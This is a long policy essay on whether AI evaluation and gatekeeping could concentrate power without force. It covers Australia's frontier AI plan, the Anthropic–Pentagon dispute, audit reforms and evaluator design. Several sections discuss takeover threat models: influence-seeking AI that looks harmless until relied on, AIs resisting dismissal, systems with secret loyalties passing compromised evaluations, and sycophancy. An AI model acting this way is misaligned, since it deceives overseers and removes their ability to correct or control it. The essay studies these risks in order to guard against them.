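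Australia plans to impose duties on AI companies directly. On 10 November 2026, its government announced mandatory protections that would apply to every "frontier AI" company operating there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would impose "significant penalties", with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The announcement followed a review of an incident in which OpenAI agents had got into a government health website. It set no start date and no threshold for which models count as frontier, the most consequential classification in the plan.

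| Route | Who sets the criteria | Who pays | Who can challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority (planned) | The Authority, which three developers are founding | Mostly industry, under Hassabis's proposal | No appeal announced |
| White House accord | The signatory companies, at their meetings | Presumably each company | No procedure, since the accord is not enforceable |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature decides who is covered, and each developer writes its own framework | The developer | The developer, in court |
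| EU AI Act | The EU's legislators and the Commission, with details from standards bodies and the code | The developer pays for its tests and the public for the regulator | The developer, before the Commission and the EU's courts |
| Australian plan | The government, which has yet to set thresholds | Not announced | Not announced |

Appeals mainly protect developers. A company can contest a finding that its model is dangerous, but someone who thinks an evaluator has passed a dangerous model usually has no comparable right. The EU goes a little further than the others. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risky model, and businesses that build products on a model can complain that its developer has broken the rules.

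### A government label as a sanction

Public control has its own dangers, as a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department showed in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

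Congress created that category mainly for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict its product during an operation. That is a legitimate worry for a military customer, but the department could have addressed it by buying from someone else. The designation went further and affected what other companies could buy. Hegseth initially announced that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which was broader than the procurement laws he relied on.

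A label like this can drive away customers without a fine or a seizure. Suppose a manufacturer has $1 billion of military contracts and pays $1 million a year for Claude. It will probably cancel the subscription even if its engineers think the model is safe and its lawyers think the designation is invalid, because losing the contracts would hurt it far more than losing Claude. The dispute was over terms of use, and the model had not failed an evaluation, but the word "risk" could suggest to any customer that something was wrong with the product.

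Anthropic sued in March in two courts, because the department had invoked two statutes. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case. These were interim rulings on different legal questions, so neither settled whether the government may use the label this way.

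Anthropic could at least demand that the government justify the designation to a judge. A developer that failed to win the planned Authority's approval would be in a weaker position, because a private body might not have to explain its decision. The developer might have to argue that the Authority had broken competition law, which would mean proving harm to the market as well as to itself.

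## Could AI concentrate power this way without visible force?

Employers, journals, lenders and governments each decide whom to accept, and a person rejected by one can often try another. Some researchers worry that AI could bring many of these decisions under the influence of a few companies or officials, or of AI systems themselves, without anyone making a threat. Nobody has seen this happen on a large scale, so the argument combines observed developments with predictions.

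### The argument in steps

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions give out jobs, money and legal status by evaluating people and organizations | Strong, as with drug approval, bond ratings and tribal recognition | Nothing |
| AI makes evaluation cheap, so institutions delegate it | Strong in hiring and growing in peer review | Courts, regulators and political parties will delegate as much |
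| A few suppliers shape the evaluators | Partial: one vendor has served hundreds of employers, and different developers' models share errors and tastes | A few suppliers will influence most important decisions |
| People become less able to check the results | Early: people often rely too much on machines, and some may lose skills | The loss will be widespread and hard to repair |
| Those affected cannot see or contest the result | Strong in some hiring and welfare systems | This will become normal |
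| Whoever sets the criteria steers outcomes across society | None on this scale | The whole step |

The argument would fail at the fourth step if people kept checking the machines' work, but they can have good reasons to stop. Suppose an official needs 40 minutes to check a draft decision, and a mistake she misses will take her 10 hours to deal with. Checking saves her time only if more than one draft in 15 contains a mistake. If the software gets 10% of drafts wrong, she checks them all and, if she is careful, catches every mistake. If an upgrade then cuts the error rate to 2%, she stops checking, and two wrong decisions in every hundred go out, where none did before.

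The official counts her own trouble but not the harm to the people she wrongly refuses. If she valued that harm at another 100 hours per mistake, she would keep checking until the error rate fell below about 0.6%.

People who stop checking may also lose the ability to check. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Doctors can also retrain, but an organization that has dismissed its experienced evaluators would find that harder because it might have nobody left to teach new ones.

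### Three versions of the scenario

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A machine can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it cannot learn in the same way whether electing Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants.

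Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Police forces would cut reported crimes, but eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into believing their money was changing the world. For a while people would notice such failures and choose better measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for them to correct. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

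In the scenario in the second part of his essay, machine learning also produces systems that seek influence. These systems make themselves useful and look harmless while people can still stop them. Generals might one day find that their orders to an automated army have no effect.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines why institutions serve people's interests at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of its explanation. Another part is that economies, states and cultures need people to take part in them, so a government that lets its population sicken or starve also loses workers and taxpayers. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, a state could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to look after its citizens.

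Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that don't. People would also struggle to use one institution to repair another. If voters asked the state to protect jobs, for example, the companies that profited from replacing workers could use some of their profits to lobby against those protections.

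These accounts explain why institutions might drift away from people's interests, but they do not establish how far. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Governments also have reasons besides tax revenue to look after people, such as winning the votes of pensioners, who produce little.

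Oil-dependent countries offer a rough test, which Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The Gulf states get roughly 70% of their revenue from oil and give their people little say in government, while Norway gets about 30% and is a healthy democracy. Norway may have stayed democratic because it had strong institutions before it found oil, which would be encouraging, or because it depends on oil less. Hadshar fears that governments could one day get nearly all their revenue from AI, which would make them far more dependent on it than Norway is on oil.

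80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, also by Hadshar, describes three ways a few people could come to make all the important decisions. They could seize power outright with the help of AI, or gain it through enormous wealth. The third way is what she calls "epistemic interference", the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interests. It could come from secrecy about what AI can do, changes too fast for people to follow, AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, or campaigns tailored to win over individual politicians.

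Epistemic interference is the closest of the three to power through evaluation, and researchers know least about it. Hadshar found little analysis of how it would work in practice. She thinks it probably would not produce extreme concentration of power by itself, but could stop people from resisting the other two.

In the interview she imagined an America that still holds elections. Political parties use AI to help choose their candidates, and large technology companies supply systems that favour politicians who approve of those companies. Voters have lost their jobs to AI and support whoever offers the most generous benefits, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

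A small bias could have a large effect in such a system. Suppose a party starts with 200 equally good candidates, half of them friendly to AI companies and half wary of them, and narrows the field in five rounds. In each round the software passes 55% of the friendly candidates and 45% of the wary ones. The first round leaves 55 friendly candidates and 45 wary ones, a gap that could easily arise by chance. After five rounds, about 73% of the survivors are friendly. If a different committee ran each round, and the committees leaned in different directions, much of the bias would cancel out.

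### Who would hold the power?

Hadshar compares her own scenarios with gradual disempowerment using two distinctions that together form a grid. One is whether people or AI systems end up in control, and the other is whether anyone sought that control.

| | Somebody seeks power | Power builds up without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| **People end up in control** | Executives train their company's AI advisers to favour the company | Parties and employers all buy the cheapest screening software, and its makers find that they decide who advances |
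| **AI systems end up in control** | Systems that seek influence behave well until people depend on them | Institutions hand over one decision after another until people no longer direct them |

Christiano's influence-seeking systems belong in the lower left. His story about measurable goals and most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument belong in the lower right. Power may not be concentrated there, because it could pass to a very large number of AI systems. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she does not think it matters much whether people or AI systems end up in control. She focuses on people mainly to keep the subject manageable.

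The difference between the columns matters more to investigators. If executives have biased a system on purpose, they may find an instruction, an email or a hidden training goal. If the bias comes from thousands of separate purchases, there is no culprit, and everyone involved can honestly deny having planned it. A case can also move from the right column to the left if a vendor discovers that it is deciding who advances in politics and starts to use that power. The change would be hard to notice from outside.

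### Emperors and their secretaries

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of imperial China to argue that a ruler can keep the right to decide while losing the ability to decide well. An emperor could not see the whole country or read every report, so he depended on the officials who did. Niu describes three ways these officials gained power and compares each with a feature of modern AI.

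The first is to penalize honesty, so that the ruler cannot verify what he hears. Near the end of the Qin dynasty, in 207 BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and told the emperor it was a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some kept quiet and some said it was a deer. Zhao later had the honest ones prosecuted, and the rest feared him. Niu's modern parallel is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly.

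Another is control over routing, or deciding which documents reach the ruler and when. After a major rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they gave the work to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers but came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. A famine report that arrived after he had approved a campaign could not affect that decision, even though nobody had falsified anything.

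Many AI systems also search a collection of documents and pass only the highest-ranked ones to a language model. If the model receives ten documents and the precedent that would defeat a lawyer's case ranks eleventh, the lawyer will read a fluent summary that omits it and may never learn that it exists.

The last is drafting. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself, which left him with more paperwork than one man could handle. Grand secretaries later began attaching a proposed reply to each document, which the emperor approved in red ink. He could always write his own answer, but approving theirs took far less effort. Niu compares this practice with Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu also cites tests in which leading AI tools for legal research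 gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

The Qin and Tang cases are poor examples of power without force. Zhao Gao prosecuted the officials who contradicted him, and soon afterwards he forced the emperor to kill himself. The Tang eunuchs gained command of the palace armies, then enthroned and murdered emperors. The Ming secretaries are the best example of the three because they had no army, but their power was easier to undo. Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful of them, ran the government for ten years while the emperor was young. Zhang died in 1582, and within two years the emperor had stripped him of his titles and seized his family's property.

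Niu's modern cases concern governments that wrongly demanded money from people on benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated what people had earned by spreading their annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she was claiming benefits. She would then have to find old payslips to prove she owed nothing. The Dutch tax authority used software that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Officials could in theory review each file, but they rarely overcame the presumption of guilt.

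These scandals are good evidence that automated judgements can be very hard to contest, but weaker evidence that automation hides failures from those in charge. Australian newspapers reported false debts within months of Robodebt's expansion in 2016, and the national ombudsman published a critical report in 2017. Ministers had this information, but the government continued the scheme until 2019. Both governments could also enforce the debts, so the software's mistakes were backed by force. Robodebt didn't need AI, since it calculated debts by simple averaging.

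### What a clean record can mean

Niu also tested whether governments with better digital services have fewer publicly known AI failures. For ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, Niu compared each country's score for online public services, on a United Nations scale from 0 to 1, with whether the AI Incident Database recorded any failure there the following year. The database relies on public sources such as press reports. A rise of 0.1 in a country's score went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure, but Niu found no clear link between the score and the number of recorded failures per million people.

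One explanation is that these governments are better at keeping failures out of public view. Their staff may settle complaints quietly, or their systems may pass people back and forth until they give up. The other is that they make fewer mistakes, or correct them before anyone is hurt. Suppose one country has 100 serious failures a year and the press learns of 10% of them, while another has 20 and the press learns of half. Both have ten failures on record, although the first has five times as many. Collecting more press reports would not reveal the difference. Researchers would have to check a random sample of decisions in both countries, including decisions nobody had complained about.

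Niu accepts that the data cannot distinguish concealment from safety, and calls the study a plausibility probe. Even the basic pattern is uncertain, because it comes from only 80 observations and the main result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A second method gave a result significant at 5%, but it could use only six of the ten countries, because the database had recorded failures in the other four either every year or never.

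The measures also fit the theory only loosely. The United Nations score measures online public services, not governments' use of AI. The database includes failures by private companies, such as accidents involving self-driving cars, which a government with good online services has no obvious way to hide. Niu says the analysis of the number of failures covers only cases where the database recorded at least one, but it uses all 80 observations, some of which must have had no recorded failures. The analysis therefore cannot show that digital government affects whether failures become public without affecting how many do.

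The study is best read as a warning against treating a short list of known failures as proof of safety. It provides almost no evidence that governments are hiding failures.

### Does force still decide in the end?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that armies and police matter more than rankings. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, raised a similar objection in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He thought the story had to end with AI systems controlling the means of coercion, and that Christiano's wording had misled readers into imagining a future without robot armies.

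Christiano agreed that he had described the end state poorly, but he thought people would lose control before reaching it. He expected failure to come soon after it became possible, and there are easier ways to fail than losing a war against machines. He argued that by the time robots could defeat a united humanity, it would be too late to prevent the outcome.

Shulman was describing the final outcome, and Christiano the last point at which people could change it, so both can be right. Their exchange also narrows the claim that AI could concentrate power without visible force. Force would still be available as a last resort, but the people commanding it would rely on AI systems to tell them what was happening and what they could do. A president with full control of the army could still serve someone else's purpose by acting on a false report.

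The objection is harder to answer when those who command force can find out the truth and want to act. If an elected government learns that a company's software has been favouring the company's allies, it can investigate the company, fine it or cancel its contracts. The company keeps its power only while the government doesn't know about the favouritism, doesn't care about it or can't do without the company.

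### Could people leave or build rivals?

Competition limits many gatekeepers. Someone who distrusts an AI adviser can use another one, and a company that dislikes a screening system can buy a different product. Competition works less well if the alternatives share a bias, as the models in Bone and colleagues' hiring tests often did. It also works less well if the person affected isn't the customer, such as a job applicant, who can't switch the employer's software.

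People also have to notice that a system is biased before they can reject it for that reason. Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours raised research suggesting that most people still get their news from established outlets and are harder to fool than many fear. The interviewer also said that few ChatGPT users would expect impartial answers about OpenAI. Hadshar agreed that a very biased system might drive people away, but she worries more about moderate bias, which would give them less reason to leave. She also expects information to become so plentiful that journalists and judges will need AI to filter it. If they relied on a biased filter, it could do a lot of damage even if the public distrusted AI.

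Open models make it easier to compete. A small newspaper could use one to check a government's figures, and a tribe could use one to search archives for its petition for much less than historians charge. Hadshar agrees that AI could make it much easier for everyone to find the truth. She still expects large companies and governments to have an advantage, because they have more data and computing power and may keep their best models to themselves.

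Whether that gap matters depends on the task. Checking a calculation doesn't require the best model, so a good free one may be enough to expose a false claim. In a contest of persuasion or strategy, the side with the better model may win even if both sides have improved. Wider access to expertise also can't replace recognition, since a tribe with an excellent petition still needs the Department of the Interior to accept it. Open models therefore weaken gatekeepers whose power comes from knowing more than other people, but do much less to those whose power comes from law or from everyone else's reliance on their approval.

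### If nobody is in control, is it power?

In the right-hand column of the grid, outcomes change without anyone choosing them. Guzzini would call this governance and say that nobody has power over the people affected. Kulveit and colleagues can fully accept this objection, because they argue that people could lose influence without any AI system or person trying to take it from them.

The objection does count against the final step in the argument, which assumes that somebody sets the criteria and can use them to steer outcomes. Often several parties shape a criterion, as in the insurance company example, and none of them can predict its effects. To steer outcomes, someone must be able to change the system and see what follows. Most employers can't do both, but a large AI company that supplies the model and collects data on how customers use it may be able to.

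### Could people take control back?

People might end soft control if it does harm. Shulman argued that Christiano's intermediate stage would be unstable because people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage. He thought the future would probably go to one extreme or the other. In the same exchange, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

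In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why delegation could become irreversible. He imagined people handing work to 100 billion AI workers. Nobody else could then do the work, and the AIs would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to dismiss them. Cancelling a software contract is easy by comparison, because the customer can buy another product or hire people.

Between those extremes, how hard it is to go back depends on which staff and records an organization has kept. Suppose a welfare office replaces 200 caseworkers with software. After a year it could probably rehire many of them. After 15 years most would have retired or changed careers, and the office might have no records that were usable without the software. The office would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but claimants would go unpaid if it did.

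Reversible decisions can also do harm before they are reversed. Australia cancelled Robodebt and repaid the money, but only after several years in which people paid debts they didn't owe. A catastrophe in Kulveit and colleagues' sense would require that people everywhere permanently lose influence, and no welfare scandal or hiring system comes near that.

### How quiet control could prepare a seizure of power

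Soft control may be more dangerous as preparation for force than as a substitute for it. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, or at least not resist, so officials, judges and officers who might refuse an illegal order are an obstacle. Whoever influences the systems that screen and promote them could reduce their number over several years without dismissing anyone.

Whoever evaluates AI systems could also hide that a system has been compromised. Hadshar describes AI systems with "secret loyalties", which appear to work normally but serve one person or a small group. Armed forces would want to test for such loyalties before deploying a system. Hadshar points out that if one company's models were far ahead of the rest, only those models might be capable enough to examine the others, and the company could have biased them too. A compromised system would then receive official approval,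 and commanders would trust it more than if nobody had tested it.

During a coup, beliefs about who is winning can matter more than the number of soldiers on each side. Hadshar notes that small groups of soldiers have sometimes taken over a country by controlling information well enough to convince everyone else that they had already won. If most people and most army units learned the news through AI systems that one side controlled, that side could create the same impression with very few soldiers.

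Control over categories could also make a seizure of power look lawful. AI advisers might describe an emergency decree as constitutional, rate its opponents as security risks and find no credible evidence for their warnings. In a similar fictional scenario in 80,000 Hours' article, an AI company's executives could take control of the government by force but no longer need to. When the president proposes to block the company's merger with another AI company, economic models built on its technology predict disaster if he does, and he drops the plan.

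These stories are hypothetical, and each assumes that several safeguards fail together. Officials would have to rely heavily on one supplier, and journalists, rival companies and foreign governments would all have to fail to expose the bias in time. Hadshar also expects people who hold power today to resist losing it if they can see what is happening. She mainly worries that they won't see it, or that they will accept a generous payment to stay out of the way.

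### What could make it permanent

Dictatorships have ended through defeat in war, competition from more successful countries, popular revolt or the death of the dictator. AI could make each of these less likely to end one. If machines did the work, strikes would put no pressure on the government, and an automated army would fire on a crowd if ordered to. AI systems could go on enforcing a leader's wishes after his death. A government that controlled the whole world would have no rivals, and if there were several governments, they might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world between them.

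Hadshar doubts claims that anything would last forever, but thinks a century or even a decade of such rule would be bad enough to justify trying to prevent it. Shulman imagined AI systems taking over some countries while people kept control of others. The remaining human governments would then provide the kind of outside competition that has helped end dictatorships before.

Nearly everything that could make the control permanent involves work, weapons or territory. Someone who controlled only the rankings, summaries and tests could mislead people for years, but could not stop them from building replacements once they found out.

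## How can such power be detected and kept open to challenge?

People can build a replacement for a gatekeeper only after they notice how much depends on it. Five signs help show whether only a few parties hold the power, whether people lose much by going without their approval, and whether those affected can challenge the parties' judgements.

The simplest sign is the share of decisions that pass through one evaluator. Investigators need to count underlying systems as well as company names. If ten vendors each screen applicants for 10% of employers but all use the same language model, that model affects every decision. Investigators can also test whether evaluators are independent by sending them the same cases and comparing the number that both refuse with the number expected by chance. They can estimate what people lose by going without approval, and count how many appeal and how many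 of those win. Finally, they can check who can change the criteria and how much notice they must give.

### Two certification schemes

Suppose that countries A and B each certify software that reads X-rays. In both, certifiers receive 1,000 applications a year and refuse 200.

| Sign | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest certifier's share of applications | 30% | 60% |
| Largest share that depends on a single test | 100%, because all five certifiers license the same test | 60%, because each of the three certifiers has its own |
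| Products that two certifiers both refuse, if each refuses 20 of the same 100 (chance alone would give 4) | 19 | 8 |
| Sales that a seller loses without a certificate | 90%, because hospitals' insurers insist on one | 15%, because hospitals accept other evidence |
| Appeals against the 200 refusals | 4, of which 2 succeed | 30, of which 6 succeed |
| Who can change the criteria | The test's owner, without notice | A committee of hospitals, sellers and patients' groups, after 90 days of public comment |

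Power is more concentrated in country A, although market share alone would suggest the opposite. A seller that fails with one certifier there will almost certainly fail with the other four, and few sellers could survive without a certificate. The company that owns the test has most of the power, even though applicants never deal with it. A seller that is refused in country B can try a certifier with a different test, or sell without a certificate and lose 15% of its sales.

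Two certifiers may refuse the same products because they make the same mistakes or because the products are dangerous. To find out which, researchers would have to test some of the refused products by a different method.

The success rate of appeals is also an ambiguous sign of fairness. Half of country A's appeals succeed, but 196 of the 200 refused sellers never appealed. If an independent expert re-examined a random 50 of those 196 refusals and found 15 wrong, that would suggest about 59 uncorrected mistakes a year.

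None of these figures includes companies that expected a refusal and never applied. Researchers could look for them by comparing the products on sale in the two countries. The figures are also based on the certifiers' categories, so they can miss what those categories leave out. If both countries tested software only on adults' X-rays, developers would have little reason to make products for children, and no refusal or appeal would reveal the gap. Patients harmed by bad software that passed the test rarely know enough to complain.

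Certifiers can also manipulate the figures, for example by slowing appeals until people give up, so someone else should collect them. Accurate figures would show that sellers and hospitals could not easily escape a flaw in country A's scheme, but they would not prove that the scheme does harm, since its test may be the better one.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make evaluators more honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants there that are likely to pollute heavily must send the state's pollution board an audit every year. Until recently, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Some auditors sold reports for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements.

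*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, run with the board. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. These plants had to accept an auditor chosen by lottery. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), while plants under the old rules typically paid about 24,000. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

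Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' own readings were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the change in rules rather than from better auditors.

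Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants), or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. All four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely high readings under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they believe the high readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

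The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A truthful report therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up and the others a much weaker one.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. Because they introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, and software now makes the assignments so that neither officials nor auditors can influence them.

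### From chimneys to AI models

The same auditors reported differently when the plants no longer chose and paid them. This is the finding most likely to apply to AI, since developers who hire their own evaluators create a similar conflict of interest. However, several things that made the reform work in Gujarat would be hard to reproduce.

An engineer can check a pollution audit by returning to the same chimney ten days later and measuring the same pollutant. Repeating a test on an AI model may only confirm the score, when the real doubt is whether the test measures the danger. A bonus for accuracy would then reward evaluators for agreeing with each other. Plants knew when their auditors were coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day, and a developer can similarly prepare a model for a known test.

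Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few people can examine advanced AI models. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, reported a shortage of trained auditors. If only three evaluators are qualified, choosing among them by lottery offers little protection. An AI evaluator may also need months to understand a developer's systems, whereas a pollution auditor spent about three days a year at each plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complicated fields should keep a client for longer than a year, but that gives the two sides more time to become friendly.

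Audit reform also depends on politics. 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the experiment, attributes the reform partly to conditions specific to Gujarat. A court had ordered the audits, citizens were campaigning against pollution, and everyone involved agreed that the old system didn't work. AI developers still disagree about whether they need outside audits, and the White House accord gives no one the power to cut off a developer that fails one.

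### Assigning and paying evaluators centrally

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026, proposes a system for AI close to the one in Gujarat. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect a fee from companies that opted in, and assign auditors to them, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The clearinghouse would also need to repeat some of the auditors' tests, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee can otherwise keep the money and do very little.

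Suppose that 20 audits a year cost $5 million each. If the participating developers had $100 billion in combined revenue, a fee of 0.1% of revenue would cover the total. A company with $50 million in revenue would pay $50,000, instead of $5 million for its own audit. Central funding could therefore keep the fixed cost of audits from favouring large companies.

The main weakness is that companies can stay out, and a developer that expects a bad report has reason to do so unless customers or insurers insist that it join. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits and let officials close plants that did not submit them, about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year, often claiming that the requirement did not apply to them.

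In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl identifies a conflict between random assignment and the licensed verification organizations that some states and researchers favour. Random assignment removes these organizations' incentive to win clients by developing better tests, but without it, Scholl argues, they will compete on speed and price and do only the minimum the government requires. He doubts that fear of punishment would stop them, noting that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000.

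A weighted lottery might preserve some competition among evaluators. An evaluator whose findings held up when others repeated its tests could get two tickets instead of one, and so win more work by being accurate. The lottery's effectiveness would depend on the quality of the repeat tests.

Central assignment also creates a new gatekeeper. Under the federation's proposal, one body would decide who may audit AI companies and which audits they get. An auditor that offended it could lose both its accreditation and its income. India already has a similar system. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors. They let the government appoint an agency to set entry requirements and to certify, register, monitor and discipline auditors. The government can dismiss the agency and give it binding instructions.

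The Indian rules contain some protections, since the agency must publish a register of auditors and an annual report, and nobody can punish an auditor for misconduct without hearing the auditor's side. But auditors must keep everything they learn about a project confidential, which makes it harder for local residents to question a report. The rules also mention audits commissioned by project owners but don't explain how these fit with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the rules about who holds authority and what the public can see could undermine the auditors' credibility.

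Governments could reduce the danger by giving accreditation, assignment and appeals to separate bodies. That would cost more and take longer, but an auditor that lost its accreditation would not have to appeal to the officials who took it away.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests another option, a privately run fund that would pool money under an outside manager and set clear rules on who qualifies, such as requiring a record of testing systems by attacking them. New evaluators could then face the same problem as a new credit-rating agency, which needs customers before it can get the status that attracts them. A few small grants for evaluators without a record would help.

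### Several evaluators without shopping

Using several evaluators guards against one evaluator's blind spots, but a developer may look for the most lenient one. Suppose each evaluator wrongly passes 20% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. The overall error rates then depend heavily on how their verdicts are combined.

| Rule | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Chance that a safe model fails |
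|---|---|---|
| One assigned evaluator decides | 20% | 10% |
| The developer may try five and needs one approval | 67% | 0.001% |
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 41% |
| A majority of three assigned evaluators decides | 10% | 3% |

Adding evaluators makes the public less safe if the developer can choose among their verdicts. If every evaluator has a veto, a safe model has a 41% chance of failing. Requiring a majority of three evaluators passes fewer unsafe models and fails fewer safe ones than relying on a single evaluator, but at $5 million per evaluator it costs $10 million more. If all three used the same test and made the same mistakes, the extra $10 million would bring no improvement.

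A cheaper defence is to make developers register each evaluation before it starts and publish every result. A developer could still try evaluators until the fifth one approved its model, but customers would see the four failures. The rule would also have exposed developers who tested many versions of a model on a leaderboard and published only the best score. The rule works only if someone can find out about unregistered tests, so whistleblowers would need protection.

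### Published criteria with expiry dates

In August 2026 the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) criticized a White House plan for evaluating frontier models because the government reportedly did not intend to disclose the criteria, the companies covered or its outside partners. Without that information, outsiders could not tell whether officials had held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

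Evaluators can limit gaming by publishing their methods but keeping the questions secret, a distinction Esposito and Zhang draw for benchmarks. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the American standards institute now offers evaluations on blind data. Similarly, auditors in the Gujarat experiment knew that engineers would recheck one reading in five, but not which ones.

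Expiry dates would let outsiders look for mistakes in secret test questions. If a set of questions expired after a year, its owners could publish it without spoiling the next one. The owners would have to pay for new questions every year, and developers would find it harder to compare old and new scores.

If criteria had an expiry date, somebody would have to defend them again to keep them. Without one, a rule can survive long after the reason for it has gone, because changing it takes effort. However, a committee may renew its rules without reading the evidence, and each renewal gives lobbyists another chance to weaken a good rule. If the committee can't agree, the old rule could stay in force for six months so that the field isn't left without a standard.

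Public criteria can also fail to achieve their purpose. Since 2023 New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and in practice employers decide whether theirs do. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18.

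### Reasons and appeals

A reason for a decision is useful if the person affected can see from it what to dispute. An applicant who is told "We scored you low because of a gap in employment from 2019 to 2021" can reply that she was working abroad, which she would not know to say if she were told only "Your application was not successful." Detailed reasons also help people game the criteria, but an evaluator can explain a single decision without publishing its whole formula.

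AI makes it easy to write reasons for a decision, which is useful but also risky, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its score. An appeals body could test an explanation by changing the facts it mentions. For example, if an applicant is told that an employment gap lowered their score, but filling the gap leaves the score unchanged, then the gap was not the reason.

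An appeals process can also fail because few people use it, as in country A. A gatekeeper could review a random sample of unchallenged refusals and, if many were wrong, reopen the others of the same type. Reviewing 20 of country A's 196 unchallenged refusals at $2,000 each would cost $40,000 a year. The reviewers should use a different test from the original one, or they will repeat its mistakes.

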